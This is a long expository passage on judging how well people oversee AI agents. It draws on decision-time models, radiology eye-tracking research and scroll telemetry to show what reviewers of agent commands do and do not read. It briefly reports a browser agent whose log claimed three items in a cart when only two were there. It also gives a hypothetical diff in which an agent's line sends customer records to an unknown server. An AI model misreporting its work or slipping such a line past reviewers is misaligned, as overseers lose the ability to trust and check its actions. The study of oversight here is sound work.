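- The boundary, *a*, is the amount of evidence the reviewer demands before deciding, and stands for caution. Telling people to concentrate on speed or on accuracy moves the boundary, according to *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, while changing the difficulty of the task changes the drift.

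The rest of the movement is random noise, whose standard deviation grows with the square root of time. If it is 1 after one unit of time, it is 2 after four. The drift adds up in direct proportion to time, so with *v* = 1 the total would average 1 after one unit and 4 after four if no boundary stopped it. Because the drift grows faster than the noise, a reviewer who requires more evidence before deciding is right more often.

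Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, set out formulas for the results. With unit noise and a total that starts at zero, they become:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*)

Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The formula for time follows from the one for accuracy. The total moves by *v* per unit of time on average, so its average end point is *v* times the mean decision time. The total also ends at +*a* after every correct decision and −*a* after every mistake, so its average end point is *a* times the difference between the share of correct decisions and the share of mistakes. That difference equals tanh(*va*), so the mean decision time is (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*).

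A cautious reviewer (*a* = 2) judging a clear item (*v* = 1) is right 98% of the time and takes an average of 1.93 time units. A less cautious reviewer (*a* = 1.5) judging an unclear item (*v* = 0.2) is right 65% of the time and takes an average of 2.18 units. A manager who judged them by time would think the second reviewer slightly more careful, although that reviewer requires less evidence before deciding.

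Exchanging the items shows where the extra time comes from:

| | Clear item (*v* = 1) | Unclear item (*v* = 0.2) | Item with no useful evidence (*v* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious reviewer (*a* = 2) | 98% right, 1.93 units | 69% right, 3.80 units | 50% right, 4.00 units |
| Less cautious reviewer (*a* = 1.5) | 95% right, 1.36 units | 65% right, 2.18 units | 50% right, 2.25 units |

When two reviewers judge the same item and it offers useful evidence, the more cautious one is slower and more often right. But both are slower and less often right when the item is less clear, and each is slowest when it tells them nothing and they must guess. Long times in a log will therefore go with better decisions if reviewers differ mainly in caution, but with worse ones if items differ mainly in clarity. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), which analyses more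 than 80,000 moves by professional chess players, starts from the same difficulty, that several mechanisms work in opposite directions when people choose how long to think.

The model also predicts that a reviewer with no initial leaning takes as long on average over wrong decisions as over right ones when the items are equally clear. Similarly, the airport screeners' wrong clearances took about as long as their correct ones.

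*Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* points out that researchers typically apply the model to very fast choices. Some have used it for tasks that take several seconds, but reviewing a request may involve reading several files and going back to check one. The figures above illustrate the directions in which time and accuracy can move, and are not suitable for predicting how long an approval will take.

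### Misleading evidence and initial leanings

So far the evidence has favoured the right answer, but some requests mislead the reviewer. In the request to send the auditor a file of invoice rows, for example, the tool, the recipient and the file name all favour approval. In the model, the drift on such an item is negative. With *v* = −0.2 and *a* = 1.5, the reviewer is wrong 65% of the time. Doubling the boundary to 3 makes the average decision 3.7 times as long and raises the error rate to 77%. The reviewer is more careful in the sense of gathering more evidence before deciding, but that evidence tends to favour the wrong answer.

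A reviewer may also lean towards approval before reading anything, which is reasonable after hundreds of harmless requests. The running total of evidence then starts closer to the approval boundary. *Idiosyncratic choice bias in decision tasks naturally emerges from neuronal network dynamics* (2018) explains that demanding more evidence shrinks a bias in the starting point but enlarges a bias in the drift. Extra time can overcome a reviewer's expectations, but it can't correct a misleading prompt or a reviewer's misreading of it.

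Suppose the cautious reviewer (*a* = 2) starts halfway to "approve", and the evidence is clear (*v* = 1). The formulas from Srivastava and colleagues give these results:

| Request | Decision | How often | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Approve (wrong) | 13.5% | 0.99 units |
| Bad | Reject (right) | 86.5% | 2.69 units |
| Good | Approve (right) | 99.8% | 0.99 units |
| Good | Reject (wrong) | 0.2% | 2.69 units |

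Without the leaning toward approval, the reviewer would approve only 1.8% of the bad requests, and every kind of decision would take 1.93 units on average. The leaning makes approvals quick and rejections slow, so a gap between their times may indicate bias. But approvals of bad requests take exactly as long on average as approvals of good ones, so decision times don't help find the mistaken approvals.

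*Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (Linn, Lawley and colleagues, 2024) extends this analysis to large groups of independent people with different initial leanings. It proves that the first to decide will almost certainly be those who started closest to a boundary, and that they decide in line with their leaning whatever the truth is. Noise can carry them across the short remaining distance before any useful amount of evidence has built up. In one simulation of 10,000 people, half started with no leaning and half started halfway to the wrong answer. The first decision came after about 0.01 time units and was wrong, while the last came after about 10 units and was right. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) derives a similar result for one person facing a very tight deadline.

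The last people to decide behave as though they had started with no leaning, so a very slow approval reveals little about what the reviewer expected. It isn't especially reliable either, because deciding last removes the effect of a leaning but doesn't make the evidence any clearer. In the simulated group, a person with no initial leaning would be right 73% of the time, and the last decider in a very large group does no better. If nobody in the group has a leaning, the first person to decide is as accurate as anyone else. The proofs also describe only the very first and very last decisions in large groups, not the faster and slower halves of an ordinary log.

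### The reverse-inference debate

Many psychologists distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, an idea they call dual-process theory. Some of them have used decision times to classify choices, treating the faster choice as intuitive and the slower one as considered. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object to this reasoning. It takes a true statement, that intuitive decisions tend to be fast, and runs it backwards to conclude that fast decisions are intuitive. Their case can be set out in four steps:

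1. People decide slowly when two options are about equally attractive to them, and quickly when they strongly prefer one.
2. The options on offer, and the tastes of the people choosing, determine which option people strongly prefer more often.
3. People will therefore choose that option more often and, on average, faster, even if they think in the same way every time.
4. A difference in speed is evidence about the kind of thinking only after the researcher has allowed for strength of preference.

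Their example is an experiment on whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. A researcher who happens to offer good ales and poor bourbons will find that people choose ale faster. Another who offers the same people cheap ales and fine bourbons will find that they choose bourbon faster.

They then showed the effect in real choices. In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 decisions about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the researchers found no difference in speed once they allowed for how much each person preferred the chosen option. The faster selfish choices were therefore not good evidence that selfishness comes naturally. Participants had chosen the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more selfish a participant was, the slower their generous choices were compared with their selfish ones.

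In a test with 175 students, the researchers could reverse the result at will. Each student decided how many of 40 points to put into a shared fund, which paid a return to all four members of the group. Every student played with three different rates of return.

| Return to each member per point contributed | Average contribution, quicker half | Average contribution, slower half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 14% | 38% |
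| 0.5 points | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 points | 70% | 58% |

Selfish decisions were faster than generous ones when contributing was expensive, and slower when it was cheap. The difference in the middle row could be due to chance. With the same students, a researcher who ran only the first game would have drawn the opposite conclusion about human nature from one who ran only the last.

Approval logs have the same problem. Most harmless requests are easy to recognize but most bad ones are not, so approvals are usually easy decisions and rejections are usually close ones. Reviewers who evaluate every request in the same way will therefore approve quickly and reject slowly. The difference in decision time doesn't show that they consider rejections carefully and approve everything else without thought.

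Krajbich and colleagues did not claim that people have no cooperative impulse, and their argument does not cover experiments that force people to hurry. The study they questioned also included such an experiment, and when many laboratories repeated it, Bouwmeester et al. (2017) found no sign that time pressure made people more cooperative. A gap of about 10 percentage points did appear when they analyzed only participants who had kept to their time limits. They considered this consistent with selection bias, which can arise because people who decide in time differ from those who don't. An analyst who studies only the reviews that met a time target could create a false effect in the same way.

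In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the article, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that researchers should not label a choice intuitive just because it was fast. They argue that the criticism applies to only some dual-process research. Other studies compare two versions of the same problem, one with conflicting evidence and one without, to see whether the conflict slows people down.

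In one such problem, participants learned that Paul had a 99.5% chance of being a nurse, then read a description that made him sound like a doctor. Most went with the description, but they took about five seconds longer than when the statistics and the description agreed. Those who went with the statistics were also slower when the two conflicted. The delays suggest that participants noticed the conflict, including many who gave the less defensible answer.

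The drift-diffusion model also predicts slower decisions when evidence conflicts, so the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Pennycook and colleagues concede this, but argue that the pattern of delays is easier to explain if noticing a conflict triggers a separate stage of deliberate thought. When they made the statistics less extreme (700 to 300 instead of 995 to 5), the delay shrank for people who followed the description and stayed the same for people who followed the statistics. They suggest that more of the first group had failed to notice any conflict. Both theories imply that a long decision time is a sign of conflict, and neither implies that the decision was good, so an analyst of approvals doesn't have to settle which theory is right.

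Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reached a similar view from seven studies of cooperation. Rand had co-written the earlier study that linked speed with generosity. People made very selfish and very cooperative decisions faster than those in between. When the researchers increased the conflict between helping oneself and helping others, participants took longer and made more middling decisions. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative without changing how conflicted they felt. Decision time therefore depends mainly on conflict, which is different from reflection. A developer who hesitates over a request may be torn between finishing a task on time and unease about the command, and may approve it without checking anything.

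### Distraction, disagreement and poor layout

Some long times have nothing to do with thinking. Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025), in *World of ScoreCraft*, asked 16 sleep technologists to classify 30-second pieces of one-hour sleep recordings, and timed each decision from the previous one. The researchers discarded 598 of the 9,158 times as implausibly long. The discarded times averaged 3,211 seconds, almost 54 minutes, while the rest averaged 2.0 seconds. Including them would have raised the overall average to about three and a half minutes, making the technologists appear very thorough.

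The experiment mainly tested how recommendations affect people's decisions. In some sessions, half of the pieces came with a suggested sleep stage, labelled on screen as coming from either a human or an AI. The researchers deliberately made a fifth of the suggestions wrong. They judged both the suggestions and the technologists' answers against the majority view of the 16 participants.

| | Standard recording: accuracy | Self-applied home recording: accuracy |
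|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| No suggestion | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Wrong suggestion | 82.1% | 74.2% |

Technologists took about 2.2 seconds when the suggestion was wrong and 2.0 seconds when there was no suggestion. The paper reports different sizes for this slowdown elsewhere, so its direction is more reliable than its size. A natural reading is that technologists noticed something odd about the wrong suggestions, hesitated, and then accepted some of them anyway. If so, the extra time reflects a disagreement with the suggestion that often ended in the technologist accepting it.

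The difficulty of the recordings is another possible explanation. The researchers planted errors in only 20% of the suggestions, but 32% of the suggestions for the standard recordings and 42% of those for the home recordings differed from the majority view. The additional mismatches came from pieces where the expert who supplied the suggestions disagreed with the majority, and these were probably the hardest to classify. Technologists would have been slower and less accurate on such pieces even without a suggestion. Under either explanation, the slower decisions were less accurate.

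A poor layout also adds time, because people have to assemble facts that the screen could have combined for them. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, published in November 2026, two of the screens contained identical facts. One listed earlier events in a log, and the other linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoice request, the second screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It left the reviewer to judge whether this was a violation.

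Participants with the linked layout decided about five seconds sooner than those with the log and caught somewhat more unsafe requests. With only 20 participants per screen, both estimates are imprecise. The uncertainty range is 0.1 to 11.0 seconds for the time saved, and from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8 for unsafe approvals. Participants with the linked layout also answered slightly more questions about the requests correctly (82% against 77%) and were better at judging how likely they were to be right, but they rejected two more of the harmless requests. The extra time spent on the log therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy, and participants may have used it to work out which events mattered.

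The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance. The linked layout did not help when a violation depended on several intermediate steps, and participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The study is best read as an example of how faster decisions can be at least as good as slower ones. A larger experiment would be needed to establish that this layout prevents bad approvals.

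Adding information had a different effect. Participants with the log took longer than those with the conventional prompt and rated the work as much more demanding (44 versus 27 on a 100-point workload scale). They also made better decisions, because the log gave them facts they needed.

### Comparisons of long times that remain informative

A single long decision time has too many possible causes to interpret, but some comparisons narrow them down. The method that Pennycook and colleagues defend is easy to apply to approvals. An analyst could prepare two versions of a request that differ in one detail, such as whether the recipient is inside or outside the company, and assign them to reviewers at random. If reviewers take longer over the version with the outside recipient, some of them noticed the detail. If the times are the same, either nobody noticed it or it did not change how hard the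 decision was. The analyst still has to look at the decisions, because most people who noticed the conflict in Paul's case went with the description anyway.

Slow approvals can also help identify decisions that deserve a second look. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) analysed experiments on risk, patience and generosity, some of which presented each choice twice. People were more likely to change a choice the second time if they had taken a long time over it the first. In the paper's example, Anne and Bob both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10, so Bob was probably closer to taking the $25. By the same logic, a reviewer who approves an unusually difficult request after a long pause may have been close to rejecting it, and a colleague might well decide differently.

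This works best for comparing one reviewer's decisions on similar items, with interruptions removed. Between two reviewers, a longer time may only mean that one reads more slowly or checks requests differently, as Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge. Their experiments also concerned preferences, which have no wrong answers, so a reversal there is a sign of doubt rather than a mistake.

If many reviewers are slow on the same request, the cause is more likely to be the request or the screen than the reviewers. The analyst can ask a few of them what they were trying to work out and whether they succeeded.

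Where the right answers are known, accuracy helps to identify the reason for a change in time. The drift-diffusion model links each combination with a likely cause:

| Change in average time | Change in accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Better | Reviewers demand more evidence before deciding |
| Longer | Worse | The evidence has become less clear |
| Shorter | Better | The evidence has become clearer, or reviewers have become more skilled |
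| Shorter | Worse | Reviewers demand less evidence before deciding |

The sleep technologists' response to wrong suggestions fits the second row, and the linked layout, if its benefit is real, fits the third. The change from the conventional prompt to the log seems to fit the first row, but reviewers there also had more to read, which the model doesn't include. Two causes can also operate at once. If a new screen makes the evidence clearer while a growing backlog makes reviewers less cautious, times would fall sharply and accuracy might not change.

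## What eye tracking shows about missed findings in radiology

A decision time covers a whole item, so it can't show which part the reviewer looked at. If a radiologist spends two minutes on a chest X-ray and fails to report a small tumour, the log is the same whether their eyes never reached the tumour or rested on it for several seconds. Eye trackers can distinguish these cases, and radiology researchers have used them for this since the 1970s, mostly to study lung nodules, the small rounded spots that can be an early sign of cancer.

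### How an eye tracker produces a dwell time

Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, explain that most modern trackers shine infrared light, which the reader can't see, on the eye. A camera follows the centre of the pupil and the light's reflection on the surface of the eye. Their relative position changes as the eye turns, so a computer can work out where on the screen the reader is looking.

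Three more steps produce the gaze dwell on a lesion, the general term for an abnormal spot:

1. The software looks for moments when the eyes stay near one point for at least about a tenth of a second, and counts each as a fixation.
2. The researcher draws a circle around the lesion.
3. The researcher adds up the lengths of all the fixations inside the circle.

The circle is necessary because people can detect a lesion without looking straight at it. Radiology researchers call the area where people can do this the useful field of view, which is much like the visual lobe in industrial inspection. They measure it in degrees of visual angle, and one degree covers about a centimetre of the screen at a viewing distance of 60 cm.

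Researchers don't agree on how large the circle around each fixation should be. Brunyé and colleagues report that the best-known study used a radius of 2.8°, or about 3 cm on the screen. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, a review of 25 eye-tracking studies, give 1° as typical. Measurements of the useful field of view don't settle the question. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite one study in which a radius of 3.5° was the most effective for finding nodules, and another in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5° from the point of fixation. They advise caution about any estimate of how much of an image somebody examined, but find comparisons between conditions more convincing.

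### Three kinds of miss

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) recorded the eye movements of clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for nodules. They divided the misses into three kinds:

- In a search error, the reader never fixates on the lesion.
- In a recognition error, the reader fixates on the lesion briefly and moves on, apparently without picking it out from the background.
- In a decision error, the reader fixates on the lesion long enough to have noticed something, but doesn't report it.

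About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The readers had therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. The exact percentages are less certain than this general result because, according to Van De Luecht and Reed, the study had only two readers. Wolfe writes that the three kinds of error are traditionally thought to be about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung.

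Suppose three radiologists report the same chest X-ray as normal, although it shows a nodule. The table lists the fixations closest to the nodule and classifies each miss using the 2.8° circle and a cutoff of 600 milliseconds between brief and long.

| | Closest fixations | Gaze dwell inside the circle | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adler | 6.0° away for 250 ms | 0 ms | Search error |
| Dr Bose | 1.9° away for 300 ms, 2.4° away for 250 ms | 550 ms | Recognition error |
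| Dr Costa | 0.8° away for 400 ms, 1.1° away for 500 ms, then after a look elsewhere 0.6° away for 450 ms and 0.9° away for 500 ms | 1,850 ms | Decision error |

Dr Adler never looked near the nodule. Dr Costa looked at it, looked away and then looked back, which suggests that something about the spot seemed odd.

Dr Bose's miss could fall into any of the three groups, depending on the researcher's settings. With a 1° circle, neither fixation counts and the miss becomes a search error. With the original circle and a cutoff of half a second, it becomes a decision error. The eye tracker recorded only where Dr Bose looked and for how long.

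### How the cutoff changes the result

Reviews of this research give different cutoffs, even when they cite the same 1978 study. Wolfe gives about half a second, Brunyé and colleagues give 600 milliseconds, and Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, give one second.

The choice can change the conclusion. Suppose researchers record 20 missed nodules. The readers never fixated on 6 of them, and their dwell times on the other 14 were 150, 220, 310, 420, 550, 640, 700, 820, 950, 1,200, 1,600, 2,300, 3,100 and 4,500 milliseconds.

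| Cutoff | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 500 ms | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 600 ms | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| 1,000 ms | 30% | 45% | 25% |

With a cutoff of 600 milliseconds, the main problem seems to be that readers see nodules and misjudge them, so a hospital might train its staff to tell nodules from harmless spots. With a cutoff of one second, the main problem in the same misses seems to be that readers look at nodules without noticing them, so a hospital might look for ways to make nodules stand out. The share of search errors doesn't change with the cutoff, though it would change with the size of the circle.

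Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, object to any single dwell-time cutoff because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. They describe an experiment that instead asked radiologists to say aloud what they were doing as they read chest X-rays. The researchers counted fewer decision errors using these comments than using dwell times. A drawback of the method is that radiologists who spoke aloud also missed fewer abnormalities, perhaps because they searched more deliberately.

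Dwell time varies between readers as well as between lesions. Williams and Drew cite a study in which experts spent less time looking at nodules than trainees did, and more of the experts' misses counted as recognition errors. Experts may fail to notice more of the nodules they look at, or they may need less time to consider and reject a spot, in which case a fixed dwell-time cutoff would misclassify their quick decisions as recognition errors.

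Cain and colleagues, whose work Williams and Drew also describe, instead derived a cutoff from thousands of recorded searches for several targets at once. It was about a quarter as long as the usual one. They found little sign of two distinct kinds of error. The drift-diffusion model fitted better, which suggests that misses after 300 and 900 milliseconds differ only in how much evidence the person had gathered. The task was a laboratory one, so the short cutoff may not suit radiology, but the result is a good reason to report dwell times as well as the share of each kind of error.

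### Looking without noticing

Whatever the cutoff, readers have often looked at the findings they miss. Van De Luecht and Reed report that in one set of results, readers had fixated on 65% of the missed nodules for more than a second, and their average dwell on the missed nodules they looked at was 3.1 seconds. Other studies in the review found much shorter dwells, averaging 0.31 seconds on missed nodules in one experiment. This tenfold difference is another sign that a cutoff from one study can't be applied to the next.

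Long dwells are more common on real nodules and false alarms than on spots that readers correctly ignore. According to Van De Luecht and Reed, readers made 50% to 80% of correct dismissals within the first second of looking, but looked for more than three seconds at 80% of the spots they reported. In one study, every dismissal made after more than three seconds was wrong. Van De Luecht and Reed caution against generalising from that single study, but the drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern for unclear items.

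The best-known example of looking without noticing comes from an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), who asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for nodules. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body, that the radiologist scrolls through. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, spread over five slices. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it. Wu and Wolfe report that those 20 spent an average of nearly six seconds on the five slices and 329 milliseconds looking at the gorilla itself. Other tests had shown that the picture was easy to see.

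Wu and Wolfe classify most of these misses as recognition errors, because the radiologists looked at the gorilla without registering that it was strange. The misses also count as recognition errors under the usual dwell-time cutoffs. With a cutoff of 250 milliseconds, however, the average dwell of 329 milliseconds would count as a decision error, meaning that a typical radiologist considered the gorilla and decided not to mention it. Wu and Wolfe think this is quite unlikely.

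Radiologists also miss real second abnormalities, which are a fairer test than a gorilla because nobody expects to find a gorilla in a lung. Orenstein, in the magazine Radiology Today, describes a follow-up led by Drew in which even experienced radiologists looking for one abnormality could completely miss another.

Experience seems to offer little protection. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed something unexpected in plain view, though the uncertainty range includes no difference. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts missed a large one more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of skill, because experts learn to filter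 out what is irrelevant to the comparison. The same filtering could lead experts to miss a relevant but unfamiliar danger. A developer who always checks an agent's commands for deleted files might look straight at an unfamiliar web address and not notice that the command sends data there.

### Scanners, drillers and stacks of images

Kundel's percentages come from flat X-rays. A chest CT scan can have 1,000 slices, and Williams and Drew cite an estimate that nodules between 4 and 10 mm take up no more than 0.01% of its volume. A small nodule appears on only a few slices, so a reader can miss it by looking at the wrong part of those slices, scrolling past them too quickly, or never displaying them. Williams and Drew point out that the classification counts all three as search errors, although they have different causes.

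The radiologists in the gorilla experiment searched the scans in two ways. Those the researchers called scanners moved their eyes widely over each slice and scrolled slowly. Those they called drillers kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the whole stack, then did the same for another part. Drilling may help because a nodule appears and disappears as the slices change, while a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next.

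Van De Luecht and Reed report that about 60% of scanners' misses were search errors, compared with 30% of drillers' misses. Drillers also found more nodules, but they read around 45 chest scans a week, while scanners read about 20, so practice may explain some of the difference. Wolfe, who took part in the experiment, does not think the data are adequate to say which method is better. Other researchers studied scans of the abdomen and pelvis and found both kinds of reader, but no difference in accuracy. Zhang and Eckstein are building a mathematical model of the two strategies, and they write in *When to Drill and When to Scan* that it remains unknown when and why either works better.

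The kind of image also affects why readers miss things. Williams and Drew bring together results from several types of scan:

| Task | Most common kinds of miss |
|---|---|
| Lung nodules on a chest X-ray | Decision errors, then recognition errors, then search errors |
| Lung nodules on chest CT | Relatively few decision errors |
| Polyps in virtual colonoscopy, a simulated flight through the colon | Mostly recognition errors, almost no search errors |
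| Masses in breast tomosynthesis, a stack of X-ray slices | Mostly recognition errors |
| Tiny calcium deposits in breast tomosynthesis | Search and recognition errors in equal numbers |

The calcium deposits are hard to see in peripheral vision, which is probably why searching matters more for them than for the larger masses. In the same research, readers found the deposits more reliably on a single slice than in a whole stack, apparently because they looked at less of each slice when there were many.

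Wolfe suggests that search errors may make up a larger share of misses as stacks of slices replace flat images. Slices make it easier to tell what a spot is, so readers misjudge fewer of them, but readers also have far more to look through and may overestimate how much they have covered. A larger share of search errors doesn't by itself mean that readers search less well. If slices prevented six of the nine decision errors in the invented set of 20 misses and changed nothing else, search errors would rise from 30% to 43% of the total, even though readers still failed to look at the same six nodules.

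### How much of an image a careful reader examines

The evidence doesn't support requiring readers to look at a minimum share of the image. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* cites a study by Rubin and colleagues in which radiologists covered only 26% of the lung tissue but fixated on about 75% of the nodules. Either they knew where to look or their peripheral vision guided them. Wu and Wolfe compare this to searching a kitchen for a pepper grinder, where people don't start with the floor. Looking at less of an image is one sign of growing expertise.

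Readers also missed many nodules they had looked at. Van De Luecht and Reed report that the readers in Rubin's study detected between 12% and 55% of the nodules, although 75% came into view. They add that training people to view X-rays in a fixed order made them cover more of the image, but they did not find significantly more nodules.

*Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (2026) found that better readers of chest X-rays adjust their effort to the image. (Microsaccades are tiny eye movements during a fixation.) The study divided readers into three groups by accuracy. Average response times did not differ significantly between the groups, but the most accurate readers were faster than the least accurate when the nodule was obvious and slower when it was extremely subtle.

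The most accurate group also looked directly at more of the image. This result and the finding that experts look at less can both be true, because an expert may skip areas that rarely matter and still cover the others more thoroughly than a less accurate reader does. All the readers looked at more of an image when it was difficult, so low coverage may only mean that the image was easy.

### Showing readers where they dwelt

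Readers can't easily check their own coverage, because people remember poorly where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, long enough for about 12 fixations, and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Highlighting the point of gaze during the search helped only slightly. A radiologist, or a developer reviewing a long change, may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that they looked at something.

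An eye tracker could correct this by pointing out areas the reader had not examined, or spots the reader had dwelt on without reporting anything. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) tested the second kind of feedback with lung nodules, and Wu and Wolfe say it helped. Van De Luecht and Reed put the improvement in overall performance at 16% when readers took a second look with dwell-time feedback. They list only three readers for the 1990 study, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

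In two 2017 experiments cited by Wu and Wolfe, however, feedback about eye movements did not improve people's searches. One plausible reason is that readers must work out for themselves what to do with a map of past fixations, whereas a circle around a spot that held their gaze gives them a specific place to recheck. Feedback on unexamined areas also flags many that need no examination. Wu and Wolfe suggest that an AI system could learn where lesions can and cannot occur, so that readers see only useful warnings.

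Feedback on long dwells can't help with search errors. Software that questioned every unreported spot the reader looked at for over a second would flag 5 of the 20 misses in the invented set. It would also question many correct dismissals, since 20% to 50% of them took longer than a second in the studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed. Anyone who introduces such a system should compare it with an unaided second look, which may find some missed nodules without the feedback.

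AI marks on an image also make gaze records harder to interpret. A reader may look at a marked spot only because it is marked, so a fixation there is weak evidence of how well they would have searched without the mark. How they search the unmarked areas is more informative, because any lesion that the software overlooked will be there. Marks don't guarantee a better search either. In an experiment reported by Adamo and colleagues, marks from computer-aided detection, an older way of marking suspicious areas, did not reduce how often radiologists missed a second abnormality after finding a first.

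### Applying gaze records to approvals

Researchers have begun to track the gaze of people who supervise coding agents, and the next section covers their results. Gaze analysis needs a smaller circle for text than for X-rays, because people can read words only close to the point of fixation. If lines of code are half a centimetre apart on the screen, a 2.8° circle reaches almost six lines above and below the point of gaze. Suppose a developer approves a 40-line script after reading only the first 25 lines, and line 30 deletes a folder. An analyst using the 2.8° circle would wrongly conclude that the developer had looked at line 30. A 1° circle reaches only two lines each way, so it would avoid this error, provided the tracker is accurate enough to tell neighbouring lines apart.

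If the developer had not seen the script before and their eyes never came within a degree of line 30, they almost certainly did not read that line. This is stronger evidence than a short decision time because it identifies what the developer skipped. It is also stronger for text than for images, since radiologists can sometimes sense from a glimpse that a scan is abnormal, but people can't read a folder name that way.

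A two-second dwell on line 30 is much harder to interpret. The developer may have understood the line and wanted the folder deleted, misread the folder's name, or stopped there while thinking about something else. To find out, someone would have to ask the developer what the line does, or test whether they reject a script where the same line deletes a folder they need.

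## What opening, scrolling and cursor records add

Most review tools have no eye tracker, but many can record what a reviewer opened, scrolled, expanded and clicked. These records, known as interaction telemetry, can show that line 30 of a script never appeared on a developer's screen, in which case the developer can't have read it unless they saw it some other way. If the line did appear, the records can't show that the developer read it.

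### What each event proves

Code reviewers usually work from a diff, which shows the lines a change adds or removes. The table lists events a tool could record while someone reviews a diff and its accompanying files. The middle column assumes the reviewer had not seen the content elsewhere, such as in a code editor.

| Event | What its absence proves | What its presence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
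| The reviewer opened the diff or attachment | They decided without seeing the content | They may have closed it at once, or the tool may have opened it automatically |
| The critical line entered the window | They did not read that line | They may have been reading other lines, or been away from the desk |
| The line stayed in view longer than a glance | They did not have time to read it | They may have spent that time on the rest of the window |
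| The reviewer expanded collapsed details | They decided without the hidden text | They may expand everything out of habit |
| The cursor stayed near the text | Almost nothing, since many people read without moving the mouse | They were probably looking somewhere nearby |
| The reviewer ran a test or checked a source | They relied on reading, or on somebody else's check | The test may not have covered the fault, or they may have misread the result |

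Records of opening are most useful for short prompts such as `python3 setup.py`, where a minimum reading time doesn't help. Records of expanding are useful when a tool collapses long files, because a reviewer can then scroll through a whole diff without displaying the important part.

Checking a source is stronger evidence of scrutiny than reading an agent's account of its own work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to order a pizza. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. Telemetry would have shown the participant diligently reading the log, but the cart's actual contents were on the shop's page.

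The researchers later gave 12 participants a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A record that somebody opened a well-designed summary is therefore weak evidence that they would have caught a mistake in it.

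### A dangerous line at line 180

Suppose an agent proposes a 240-line diff in which line 180 sends customer records to an unfamiliar server. The reviewer's window shows 40 lines at a time. Line 180 first appears when the window reaches lines 141 to 180, and disappears once the window starts at line 181. Five reviewers approve the change:

| What the reviewer does | Time line 180 is in view | What the record supports |
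|---|---|---|
| Reads the first 100 lines and approves | None | Did not read line 180 |
| Presses a key that jumps straight to the end | None | Did not read line 180 |
| Drags the scrollbar to the end in 1 second | 0.2 s | Did not have time to read line 180 |
| Scrolls steadily to the end in 20 seconds | 4 s | May have noticed line 180 |
| Stops for 30 seconds at lines 161 to 200, then goes to the end | At least 30 s | Could have read line 180 |

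Four of the five reached the end of the diff. A tool that stores only the furthest point reached would give the same result for all four, so tools should store the range of visible lines whenever it changes.

The reviewer may not have read line 180 in the four seconds it was in view, because 80 lines (141 to 220) passed through the window in that time. At three fixations a second, the reviewer's eyes paused about 12 times. If each pause fell on a random line in the 40-line window, the chance that at least one fell on line 180 would be 1 − (39/40)^12, or 26%. Even then, a single pause would rarely be enough to read the whole line.

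The reviewer who stopped for 30 seconds could have read line 180 several times. At an average reading speed for prose, about four words a second, 30 seconds is enough for 120 words. If each line has eight words, that covers 15 of the 40 lines in the window. The reviewer might have read 15 well-chosen lines, read 15 less useful ones, or spent the time on the phone.

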